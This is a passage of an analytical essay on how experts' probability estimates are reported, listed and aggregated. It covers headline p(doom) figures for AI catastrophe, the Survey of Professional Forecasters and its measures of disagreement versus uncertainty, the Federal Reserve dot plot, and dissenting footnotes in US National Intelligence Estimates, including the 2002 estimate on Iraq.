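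Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept both parts of Hubinger's estimate, the "more than" and the ten-year timeframe. Other reports changed one or the other. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) turned the lower bound into a flat 10%. Scribner called it a "non-zero chance", a phrase weak enough that even LeCun could accept it. In the CNN story *‘Gambling with our lives’*, which at least one local station republished, Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman reversed the bound and wrote that Hubinger put the chance "under 10%".

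The time horizon shifted too, probably because Coxon had mentioned the end of the decade and Hubinger the next ten years. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" below the headline and "within the next decade" in the article. Shendruk, who was criticising the figure, gave the deadline as 2030. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, but spread evenly until the end of 2030 it is about 2.4% a year, more than twice as high.

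Hubinger added context that people rarely repeated when they cited his estimate. Gold and colleagues report that he pointed, in a follow-up post, to Anthropic's risk report, which says that present AI poses little risk of this kind. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* stressed that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's.

News sites also repeated the figure. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), which is tagged "ai-assisted", also appears on the website of 650 KENI, another American radio station. Someone who searched for expert opinion that week would have found many pages giving the 10% figure, nearly all of them repeating one man's post.

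More researchers then gave their own figures. In a video collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the chance of extinction was "at least 10%", which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Days later, Irving (2026) gave a figure of about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* and called for a pause in AI development. Wikipedia's table dates the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's figure of 5–50% to late October.

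Publicity leads people to state numbers they may have held for years, so these entries are not evidence of a sudden rise in concern. Fortune pointed out that more senior people had made Coxon's argument at least four times since 2023, and that the difference was how many people heard it. Some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing. That is hard to believe of Coxon, who told Axios he left before any of his equity vested, but it is a fair question about people who still hold shares.

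Lower bounds like Hubinger's and Nanda's are hard to place in a list. "More than 10%" is compatible with both 11% and 90%, but in practice it is listed next to estimates of 10%. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that readers who see only a cautious minimum anchor on the lowest number the writer finds reasonable.

### Who gets onto a list, and who stays there

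Unlike a pooled figure, a public list shows the spread of views without any calculation. It also names the person behind each view, so readers can look up what that person meant and consider what they know and what they stand to gain. Readers can't do this with the 5% median from ESPAI because its respondents are anonymous.

The spread of figures on a public list doesn't represent the spread of expert opinion, because nobody sampled the people on it. They are there because they are well known, gave a number in public and caught a compiler's attention. The median for 37 people in Wikipedia's table is 20%, four times ESPAI's, if one takes the midpoint of each range and treats bounds as exact figures. This leaves out Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, whose entries say only ">0%". The median shouldn't be read as an estimate of any one risk, since it mixes takeover with extinction and figures from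 2011 with figures from 2026, but it does show how far the table's membership differs from the field's.

A survey from February 2026 shows how strongly answers can depend on who responds, even when everyone gets the same question. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with half the answers between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers for a similar question.

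The organisers warned that people who work on these risks have mostly already decided the risks are serious. One critic added that the guest list favoured people with a particular set of ideas. Both points are fair, and they make the spread of answers within the group more striking. Answers ran up to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Some of the difference came from the wording. For example, one respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

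Compilers also choose which surveys to include. PauseAI lists the mean from a 2021 survey of 44 AI safety researchers, but leaves out another survey from around the same time that went to some of the same organisations. The 75 respondents to that second survey gave a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI.

Public lists probably overrepresent extreme estimates, both high and low, because 0% or 99% gives an interviewer a better headline than 4%. But some people with high estimates may keep quiet in public for fear of looking like cranks, which would reduce the number of high figures on a list. Lists also miss people who answer in words. For example, Altman has called the risk big enough to take seriously, which is more informative than ">0%".

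Christiano's entry is out of date for the same reason. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he spoke of a high risk of takeover within three years. He had put the chance of a takeover at 22% in 2023, so he is probably more worried now, but the lists still have him at 50% because he hasn't given a new number. Other entries change even though the person's view hasn't. A copy of Wikipedia's table on Sizzltek Wiki, from August 2025, has Musk at 10–30%. He is now listed at 10–20%, citing an article from March 2024.

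Stale or loosely defined figures can end up in research. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes the estimates for its nine scenarios from PauseAI's list. The paper breaks doom into four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), or its goals start out well but it can't correct them when they go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

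The economists chose values for the four steps that roughly reproduce each listed figure, and they warn readers not to attribute those values to the people named. For Bengio's 20%, they set all four at 0.5, which gives 19%. For Amodei's 10–25%, they treated transformative AI as certain and a takeover as fairly unlikely (1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5), which gives 20%. Two people with nearly the same number could therefore expect very different futures and want different policies.

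The paper says that p(doom) figures typically refer to extinction within this century, but several on the list do not. This doesn't undermine its main conclusion, because it argues that even a low risk would justify heavy spending on AI safety. The mismatch would matter more for a study whose conclusion depended on whether the risk was 2% or 20%.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to the numbers themselves, however well the terms are defined, because they regard them as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". They think forecasters' hunches about extinction are no better than anyone else's, so governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

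Shendruk repeated the argument for a general audience the week after Hubinger's post, and called his figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks the public trusts such a number because of the speaker's reputation, even though there is no method behind it. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents.

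Some of the people on the lists would accept much of this criticism. Hinton calls the estimates gut feelings. Irving writes that he isn't claiming precision, and that his 50% reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved. In Lohn's terms, much of that figure may be ignorance. Irving disagrees with the critics about what to do, because he expects the answers to those questions to come too late to be useful.

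In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful for policy even when the event is rare or unprecedented. One reason is that any decision about a risk implies a guess at its size. A government that rejects a safety rule is acting as if the danger is too small to justify it, even if no official writes down a percentage. And if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest they might.

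The implied guess can be very small, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rule costs $50 billion and would halve the risk of extinction. If each of 8.2 billion lives is valued at only $1 million, the rule is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.0012%, or about 1 in 80,000. The mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons similarly in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular view of the risk, but notes that reducing it by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

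These calculations need a guess about how much a policy would help, which may be as hard to make as a guess about the risk. The reply also shows only that policymakers have to guess, which is no reason to take their guess from a list of well-known people's estimates.

The disagreement among the listed figures may not matter for cheap precautions, since nearly everyone on the lists gives a figure well above the 0.0012% needed to justify them. It matters more for expensive ones. A long pause that cost $50 trillion and halved the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1.2%. The XPT's superforecasters, who put the risk at 0.38%, would reject it, while its AI experts, who put it at 3%, would accept it.

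## Economic forecasts: whether disagreement measures uncertainty

Few people on the public lists say how unsure they are of their own figure, so readers tend to judge that from how far apart the figures are. Economists have long done the same with inflation, assuming that the more forecasters disagree, the more uncertain the future is. Most of the evidence suggests that disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. Economists use it because anyone can calculate it from published forecasts, while most surveys never ask forecasters how confident they are. One American survey has asked since 1968, which has let economists check whether disagreement tracks uncertainty.

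### A survey that asks how sure forecasters are

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research institute, started what is now the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Victor Zarnowitz, an economist at the University of Chicago, promoted it for years, but by 1990 he had retired, the sponsors had lost interest and the survey had stopped. *Fifty Years of the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Croushore and Stark, 2019) describes how it resumed. Dean Croushore, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had just used the data in a research project and arranged for the bank to take over the survey. He and a colleague filled in the one missing quarter by asking forecasters for printed copies of the predictions they had made at the time.

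About 40 forecasters, mostly from business and finance, now take part in a typical quarter. They give point forecasts, single numbers such as 2.3% growth next year. For a few variables they also give density forecasts, in which they divide a probability of 100% among ranges of possible outcomes. For growth in 2020, the ranges ran from a fall of more than 3% to a rise of more than 5.9%. If two people give the same point forecast, one might still put 90% on a single range while the other spreads the 100% over six.

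The Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* web page provides the mean and median forecasts and every individual response, labeled with an identification number instead of a name. Croushore and Stark explain that research suggests some forecasters give extreme numbers to stand out when they are named, and that anonymity removes this motive. People on p(doom) lists are named, so they have that motive.

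The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, with a little under 60 respondents on average.

### Splitting the variance

Philadelphia Fed staff average the density forecasts range by range and publish the result. The average can be wide because individual forecasters are unsure, because they disagree, or for both reasons. A short derivation separates the two causes.

Suppose forecaster i's distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The variance of any distribution is the average of the squared outcomes minus the square of the average outcome, so forecaster i's average squared outcome is σᵢ² + μᵢ². The averaged distribution gives every forecaster equal weight. Its average squared outcome is therefore

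average of σᵢ² + average of μᵢ².

Its mean is μ̄, the average of the individual means. Subtracting the square of that mean gives its variance:

V = average of σᵢ² + (average of μᵢ² − μ̄²).

The part in brackets is the variance of the individual means, which measures disagreement. The variance of the averaged distribution is therefore this term plus the average individual variance, which measures individual uncertainty.

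Two forecasters can each be confident but far apart. One might expect inflation of 1% and the other 5%, each with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of half a percentage point. Two others might both expect 3%, but each with a standard deviation of 2.06 points.

| Pair | Average individual variance | Variance of the means | Variance of the averaged distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
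| Sure but far apart | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Agreed but unsure | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The two pairs' forecasts are very different, but both averaged distributions have a mean of 3% and a variance of 4.25 and differ only in shape. If each person's distribution is a bell curve, the chance of inflation between 2.5% and 3.5% is about 0.1% under the first pair's average and about 19% under the second pair's.

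Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, credit the econometrician Kenneth Wallis with working out this decomposition for survey data. They warn against using the width of the averaged distribution to measure uncertainty. Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, are more sympathetic to this practice. They compare the reader of forecasts to a patient who gets different diagnoses from two doctors and so has reason to be unsure, however confident each doctor is.

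But disagreement can also be a sign that the average forecast is more accurate than the individual ones, as their model shows. Suppose every forecaster has some private information, uses it well and reports honestly how unsure they are. The forecasters then disagree because each knows something the others don't, and averaging their forecasts combines what they know. With many such forecasters, the error variance of the average forecast is the individual variance *minus* the disagreement. If the individual variance is 1 and the disagreement is 0.25, the average forecast has an expected squared error of 0.75, while the averaged distribution has a variance of 1.25.

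That doesn't help much if the forecasters differ because some of them misunderstand how the economy works. AI forecasters seem closer to this case, since they have mostly read the same arguments and drawn opposite conclusions.

### Testing the shortcut

In 1987, Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros tested whether disagreement among forecasters tracks the uncertainty of individual forecasters, and found only a weak positive relationship. Their data ended in 1981 and included only 10 to 13 observations for each forecast horizon.

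Giordani and Söderlind used data from 1969 to 1999 and reached a more favourable conclusion, that disagreement is a good proxy for uncertainty about inflation. Disagreement had a 0.85 correlation with the standard deviation of the averaged distribution. Some of that correlation is automatic, since disagreement is one of the two components of the averaged distribution's variance. The correlation between disagreement and the median forecaster's own standard deviation was only 0.46.

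Giordani and Söderlind stood by their conclusion in a 2001 revision, arguing that disagreement is a better proxy for uncertainty than earlier research had indicated. In their 2003 article, the correlation between disagreement and individual uncertainty was 0.60 for forecasts made in the first quarter of the year and between 0.46 and 0.68 for the other quarters.

Rich and Tracy (2006), in *The Relationship between Expected Inflation, Disagreement, and Uncertainty*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They matched 4,227 density forecasts from 1968 to 2003 with point forecasts by the same people. They calculated average individual uncertainty by subtracting the disagreement from the variance of the averaged distribution.

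They tried a second pair of measures, based on entropy. Entropy is zero when a forecaster puts all the probability in one range and highest when it is spread evenly over all of them. To measure disagreement, they sorted the point forecasts into the same ranges and calculated their entropy. The table gives the correlation between disagreement and individual uncertainty for each of the four surveys that ask about the same year's inflation.

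| Survey | Measured by variance | Measured by entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of the year before | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| First quarter | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Second quarter | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| Third quarter | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Rich and Tracy saw no decisive reason to prefer either column. But nearly every study that uses disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty measures it by the variance or standard deviation of point forecasts, and that measure did worst. It also understated individual uncertainty, which was about five times as large.

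The size of the disagreement matters if it is to be used as an error bar. Giordani and Söderlind drew bands around the average inflation forecast for each of 31 years, using three different standard deviations, and counted how often actual inflation fell inside the bands.

| Standard deviation used | Inside the 95% band | Inside the 80% band | Inside the 66% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged distribution | 90% | 84% | 58% |
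| Median forecaster's own | 84% | 68% | 35% |
| Disagreement alone | 61% | 39% | 29% |

Outcomes fell outside the range implied by the spread of forecasts in about four years out of ten. If that spread had matched the range of likely outcomes, this would have happened in one year out of 20. The averaged distribution did best, which suggests that individual forecasters were overconfident and that including their disagreement compensated for it. Other research is mixed. Michael Clements found in 2014 that forecasters in the same survey were underconfident up to a year ahead and overconfident beyond that.

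Results from Europe mostly support the skeptics. Clements and colleagues report that two studies of the European Central Bank's survey, from 2016 and 2020, found little support for using disagreement as a proxy, and so did a 2008 study of the Bank of England's survey of outside forecasters. When the authors of the Bank of England study added the financial crisis to their data, they got a strong positive correlation, but it came largely from a few observations at the start of the crisis. (Rich and Tracy are two of the three authors of this review, so it is hardly a neutral referee, though much of the evidence in it is other people's.)

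Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, studied individual forecasters in the European survey rather than averages. In a later study (2021), they found no economically meaningful link between a forecaster's uncertainty and how far that forecaster was from the others, either before or after the financial crisis. Their explanation is that confidence is largely a personal trait. Some forecasters habitually give narrow distributions and others give wide ones, and these habits change slowly, whereas disagreement tends to rise and fall for everyone at once.

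Giordani and Söderlind had noticed a similar pattern in the American data, where forecasters far from the median were, on average, as sure as those close to it.

### Why the studies reach different answers

The findings conflict partly because the studies cover different periods. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng argued in 2010 that part of a forecaster's uncertainty is shared, because future shocks will upset everyone's forecast alike, and that disagreement can't capture this part. Disagreement follows total uncertainty fairly well when the economy is calm, because the shared part is then small and steady, but not in turbulent times. They found some support for this in the American survey. The Bank of England result seems to point the other way, but a single crisis in which disagreement and uncertainty both jump can produce a high correlation even if the two are only weakly related in other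 years.

The samples are also small. Rich and Tracy had 33 observations for most quarters. With that many, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.60, even if one treats every year as independent. On that evidence alone, disagreement could be worthless as a measure of uncertainty or about as good as Giordani and Söderlind thought.

The choice of method also affects the results. Giordani and Söderlind fitted a bell curve to each forecaster's probabilities, but 21% of the responses in Rich and Tracy's data used only one or two ranges, too few to determine a unique curve. Rich and Tracy suspect that the fitted curves made uncertainty look smoother than it was. Giordani and Söderlind also limited the influence of outliers when measuring disagreement, which cut the average by nearly half, from 0.66 to 0.35. This choice is a matter of judgement, because a few eccentric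 forecasts could be treated as noise or as part of the disagreement.

Entropy doesn't rely on the bell curves, but it ignores how far apart the ranges are. Someone who splits their probability evenly between "0 to 2%" and "2 to 4%" gets the same entropy as someone who splits it evenly between "0 to 2%" and "8 to 10%", although the second person is much less sure what inflation will be.

The ranges have also changed. For inflation, the American survey used ranges one percentage point wide until 1981, two points wide until 1991, one point until 2013 and half a point after that. Wider ranges make individual forecasters look less certain if researchers measure uncertainty by variance, and more certain if they measure it by entropy. In 1985, forecasters put 60% of their probability on inflation "below 4%", an open-ended range, so researchers can tell almost nothing about how low they thought it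 might go. The European survey had the same problem with growth in early 2009, when forecasters became more pessimistic than its lowest range allowed for.

The pandemic made this worse. In the second quarter of 2020, the organisers of both surveys extended some of the ranges and made the outer ones much wider, which complicates any comparison of uncertainty before and after. Clements and colleagues mention the alternative of asking forecasters for percentiles of their distribution, so that nobody has to guess the right ranges in advance. But changing the question format can affect the answers too. There was a 17-year gap between AI Impacts' respondents who gave years and those who gave probabilities.

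### A point forecast and the beliefs behind it

All of this assumes that a point forecast is the middle of a person's distribution. In 2009, Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams tested this by comparing point forecasts with the probability distributions that the same people gave in the American survey. Most point forecasts were close to the mean, median or mode of the person's own distribution. Those that weren't tended to be more optimistic about the economy than the distribution was.

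The mean, median and mode can be far apart when a distribution is lopsided. Suppose two economists both see a 60% chance of 2% growth and a 40% chance of a recession in which output falls by 1%. One reports the most likely outcome, 2%, and the other the mean, 0.8%. They appear to disagree by 1.2 percentage points, although they believe the same thing. Forecasters do differ somewhat in which measure they report. In special surveys in 2008, 2013 and 2018, the European Central Bank asked them what their point forecasts stood for. Most said the mean at first, but more of them now report the median or the mode.

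Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, objects both to using disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty and to substituting a consensus figure for individual forecasts. One reason is that the panel keeps changing. Suppose five forecasters expect inflation of 2% and five expect 4%, for a mean of 3%. Next quarter, two of those who expected 4% don't reply, and nobody changes their forecast. The mean falls to 2.75%, and a journalist could report that economists have cut their inflation forecasts even though none of them has.

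In a 2011 paper, Engelberg, Manski and Williams wrote that analysts can ignore these changes only if forecasters join at random and their expectations don't affect whether they reply. They propose filling in each missing forecast with a high and a low value, which gives a range for the true change. This assumes that the missing forecasters changed their forecasts no more than those who replied both times. In the example, nobody who replied both times changed their forecast, so the range narrows to zero, the true change.

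This requires individual forecasts, not just the mean, and some way to tell which ones come from the same person. The Philadelphia Fed provides both, and it occasionally asks forecasters for their reasons. After the Federal Reserve announced a 2% inflation target in 2012, the Philadelphia Fed asked its panel how the target had affected their long-run forecasts. Almost three quarters said their forecasts were practically the same as the target. Eight forecast more than 2% because they didn't believe the Federal Reserve would reach it.

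### The Federal Reserve's dots

In 2012 the Federal Reserve began publishing its policymakers' views on interest rates in a chart known as the dot plot. Each dot shows the rate that one of up to 19 unnamed officials considers appropriate for the end of a given year. Because the chart doesn't pool these views, readers can see the whole spread, including any clusters.

News reports often misread the Federal Reserve's dot plot by treating the median dot as the Federal Reserve's plan. The 19 officials who submit dots don't vote on them, and only 12 of those officials vote on interest rates at any one meeting. Each dot shows the rate an official would want if the economy developed as that official expects, not a promise or a forecast of what the committee will decide. Jerome Powell, then the Federal Reserve's chair, told reporters in June 2021 to take the dots with a big grain of salt.

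The other mistake is to read a tight cluster as confidence. In June 2020, 15 of the 17 officials put the appropriate rate for the end of 2022 close to zero. The actual rate at that date was above 4%. In the same set of projections, nearly all the officials had described the outlook for growth as more uncertain than usual. If each official had given a density forecast for the interest rate, readers could have seen how much weight they gave to a sharp rise.

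The chart also doesn't connect an official's dot to that official's forecasts for inflation and unemployment, so readers can't tell from it whether two officials want different rates because they expect different inflation or because they would respond differently to the same inflation.

### From inflation to a yes-or-no event

Surveys about AI include density forecasts when the answer is a date. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave years by which there was a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of artificial general intelligence. But each person gives a single probability for extinction, because it either happens or doesn't.

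Forecasters in the American survey estimate the chance that the economy will shrink in the current quarter and in each of the next four. In 2002 David Leonhardt of the New York Times named the average estimate for the next quarter the Anxious Index. Like the average estimate of AI risk, the index is a pooled probability of a yes-or-no event, but the outcome is known within months.

The decomposition still works. Count the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives it probability p has a distribution with mean p. Because 0 and 1 are their own squares, the average squared outcome is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging the forecasters' distributions gives the event a probability of p̄, the mean of the p's, so

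p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of the p's.

For the ten forecasters split between 0.1% and 20%, the variance of the pooled forecast is 0.0904. Of this, 0.0805 is the average variance of the individual forecasts and 0.0099 is the variance between forecasters. The next table compares this group with two other groups of ten.

| Group | p̄(1 − p̄) | Average of p(1 − p) | Variance of the p's |
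|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 0 |
| Five at 0.1%, five at 20% | 0.0904 | 0.0805 | 0.0099 |
| Nine at 0%, one at 100% | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |

The total is practically the same in all three rows because it depends only on the mean. Someone who knows only that the average answer was 10% can work out the total but not how much of it is disagreement.

In the middle row, disagreement makes up only 11% of the total even though the two camps differ by a factor of 200. Variance depends on differences in percentage points, and 0.1% and 20% are only about 20 points apart. For anyone who cares about ratios, as people usually do with small risks, the spread of the log odds is a better measure.

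A bigger difference is that an economist forecasting inflation can expect 3% and be very sure or very unsure of it, because a density forecast gives the mean and the variance separately. For a yes-or-no event, the probability p determines the variance, p(1 − p). The second column therefore shows how unsure people are whether the event will happen, given their probabilities, but not how firmly they hold those probabilities. Lohn's share for ignorance would record that separately.

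A single probability doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. One person might think the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if AI systems turn out to be controllable and 20% if they don't, and consider both equally likely. Their overall probability would be 10.05%. Someone else might also say 10.05% but expect to keep that estimate whatever anyone discovers about controlling AI. Learning whether AI systems are controllable would change the first person's estimate to 0.1% or 20%, but wouldn't change the second person's.

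The same formula applies to the first person, with their possible future opinions in place of the ten forecasters. Learning whether AI is controllable would be expected to remove 0.0099 of the first person's 0.0904. It would remove nothing for the second person.

To find out how firmly people hold a probability, a survey has to include a further question, such as what probability they would give after a particular discovery. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the cruxes in its debate between skeptics and concerned forecasters. Yael put the risk at 22.9%, and her two forecasts that depended on the replication question were 30.5% and 19.4%. Weighted by how likely she thought each was, these have a variance of about 0.0027, which is 1.5% of her total variance of 0.177. Her figure was quite firm with respect to that question, though another question might have moved it more.

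## Dissent in US intelligence estimates

Unlike the economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, who submit separate forecasts, American intelligence agencies have to agree on a single text when the president or Congress wants their joint view of a threat. This text is called a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), and the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes it as the agencies' most authoritative and coordinated assessment of an issue. An agency that can't accept a judgement may record its own view in the same document. The agencies have worked this way since 1950.

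### Coordinating a text

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), is responsible for National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, the process starts with terms of reference, which set out the main questions and who will draft each part. One or more analysts write a draft, which representatives of the agencies then review together line by line. The representatives also assign a confidence level to each key judgement, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The heads of the agencies then approve the text. The process usually takes months.

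An agency that loses an argument over a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) can "take a footnote", which records its dissent. Carlin (2005), who ran a division of the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) for 13 years, describes the custom in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*. The footnote names the official who disagrees, and other agencies may join it. Longer dissents can get a paragraph or a box in the main text. By law, an NIE must include alternate views "whenever the Council considers appropriate" (quoted by the Congressional Research Service), which gives the National Intelligence Council a good deal of discretion.

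In the early decades, the main text of an estimate gave the view of the Director of Central Intelligence, even if most agencies disagreed. A dissent shared by three agencies could still appear only in a footnote. In 1956 the director, Allen Dulles, found that none of the other agencies shared his view of how Arab countries would react if the United States sent arms to Israel. Rather than put their view in a footnote, he gave it one paragraph and his own view the next, so that both had equal prominence.

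Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought the whole system depended on the right to dissent. He expected meaningless platitudes if the agencies had to negotiate a wording that everyone could accept, and a rebellion if the director forced his wording on them. A dissent allowed both the main text and the losing side's view to be clear, and gave an unhappy agency chief less reason to take the argument privately to the White House.

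Kent didn't think every dissent was sincere. In the late 1950s the Air Force, which wanted a large fleet of bombers, dissented from an estimate that the Soviet Union would enlarge its own bomber force only modestly. During the Vietnam War the Navy objected to any hint that supplies were reaching the south by sea, because its job was to stop them. Kent accepted that officers who had spent their careers in a service might honestly believe these claims. But it still helps to know who is dissenting, just as it helps to know whether a p(doom) figure comes from someone who works at an AI company or campaigns against AI companies.

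### What the Board meant by "a serious possibility"

An agreed text can also hide disagreement among the people who agreed to it. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent describes discovering this in 1951, after an NIE called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

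Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant by it. Their answers were spread from 20% to 80%. They had gone over the sentence together and signed it without noticing that they disagreed. It was the 29th NIE since the office had opened, and Kent wondered whether they had been agreeing on wording in this way for months while meaning different things by it.

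This is worse than a mean or a median in one respect, because the board members didn't know that they disagreed, so none of them could have recorded a dissent in a footnote. A reader of the ESPAI median at least knows that many people gave different answers, even if the headline leaves them out.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart that tied five phrases to ranges of odds, from "almost certain" (93%, give or take six points) to "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take five). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate and banned putting adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues liked the chart, some laughed, and a group Kent called the "poets" argued that language can't be that precise. Kent admitted he couldn't answer one of their points, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and that these readers will miss the writer's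 exact meaning however carefully he chooses a word. He gave up on an official vocabulary and nagged his colleagues instead.

He was just as unhappy with wording that avoids a judgement. Phrases like "apparently" and "suggests" leave out who is making the inference and why. Such phrases are attractive in a negotiation because someone who thinks an attack is unlikely and someone who thinks it is likely can both agree to call it "a serious possibility".

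### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, senators asked for an NIE on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The agencies produced one of more than 90 pages in about three weeks. They agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but disagreed about its nuclear programme, mainly over high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had been trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) records the following positions.

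| Question | Most agencies | Energy Department | INR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Yes | Yes | The evidence is inadequate to say so |
| Are the tubes for centrifuges? | Yes | Probably not | Far more likely for artillery rockets |
| When will Iraq have a weapon? | Probably within the decade | No separate view given | Unable to predict |

Most agencies called the aluminium tubes Iraq had sought compelling evidence that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted the conclusion because it found other evidence persuasive. A single count of dissenters would therefore mislead, since two agencies dissented on the tubes and only one on the programme as a whole. The phrase "most agencies" also gave the Energy Department's view of the tubes the same weight as any other agency's, although the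 department had the government's leading experts on centrifuges. The Air Force's intelligence chief disputed that Iraq was building drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons, but was outvoted by agencies that knew less about drones than the Air Force did.

INR's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme was prominent. It took up two long paragraphs at the end of the key judgements, and the opening paragraph referred readers to it. But the agencies also listed their confidence in selected judgements, including high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes, among them the nuclear one. INR's view appeared in that list only beside the forecast of when Iraq would have a nuclear weapon.

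Another dissent was easy to miss. On page 24, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore" and cited reports about Niger and other African countries. INR called those claims "highly dubious", but its objection appeared on page 84, in an annex about the tubes. In January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, citing the British government. That July, a White House official told reporters that neither Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the entire estimate, including its footnotes.

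### The version for the public

The CIA published an unclassified white paper on Iraq's weapons about a week before Congress voted. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared it with the classified judgements and found "striking differences". An appendix published by the Australian Parliament underlines every word in the classified judgements that the public version left out.

Many of the missing words were expressions of doubt. The agencies had written "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents, and the white paper stated that Baghdad had begun it. It also left out the agencies' admission that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. Officials told Senate staff that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" because the paper was supposed to represent the whole government, not just the intelligence agencies. They said the change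 was "purely for stylistic reasons", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

The white paper kept a trace of the disagreement about the tubes. It said that all experts agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges, that most thought this was their purpose, and that some thought they were probably for conventional weapons. Readers outside the government could not tell from this that "some" included the department that knew most about centrifuges. The White House did not publish the key judgements and parts of the dissents until 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion (National Security Archive, 2006).

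In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the main judgements in the estimate "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in Kerr 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). According to an article on the Global Policy Forum website, the committee found that the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public by removing the caveats. The committee also criticised the white paper for omitting the names of the dissenting agencies and dropping the Air Force's view altogether, and noted that the dissenters were widely considered the leading experts on the disputed points.

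American inspectors in Iraq later concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that the tubes were for rockets. INR and the Energy Department were right about the tubes, but only INR was right to doubt the programme. The inspectors also found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Footnotes can help readers spot a mistake only if at least one agency avoids it, and no agency had dissented from the judgement that Iraq possessed these weapons.

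### Whether anyone reads a footnote

Members of Congress could have read the classified dissents before voting. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. That summary included INR's dissent on the nuclear programme, so members' failure to read further doesn't entirely explain the vote. Some members presumably knew that one agency disagreed with the rest, and they still sided with the majority.

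A presidential commission recommended in 2005 that agencies flag their disagreements more clearly. Carlin was doubtful, because the agencies had praised dissent for years while paying little attention to it. He compares footnotes to unpleasant noises at a banquet and says nobody expects them to change anyone's mind. Space is so short that many amount to "No, not X" without an argument. He also hints that drafters sometimes change the main text at the last moment so that a footnote looks pointless, even though the dispute isn't settled.

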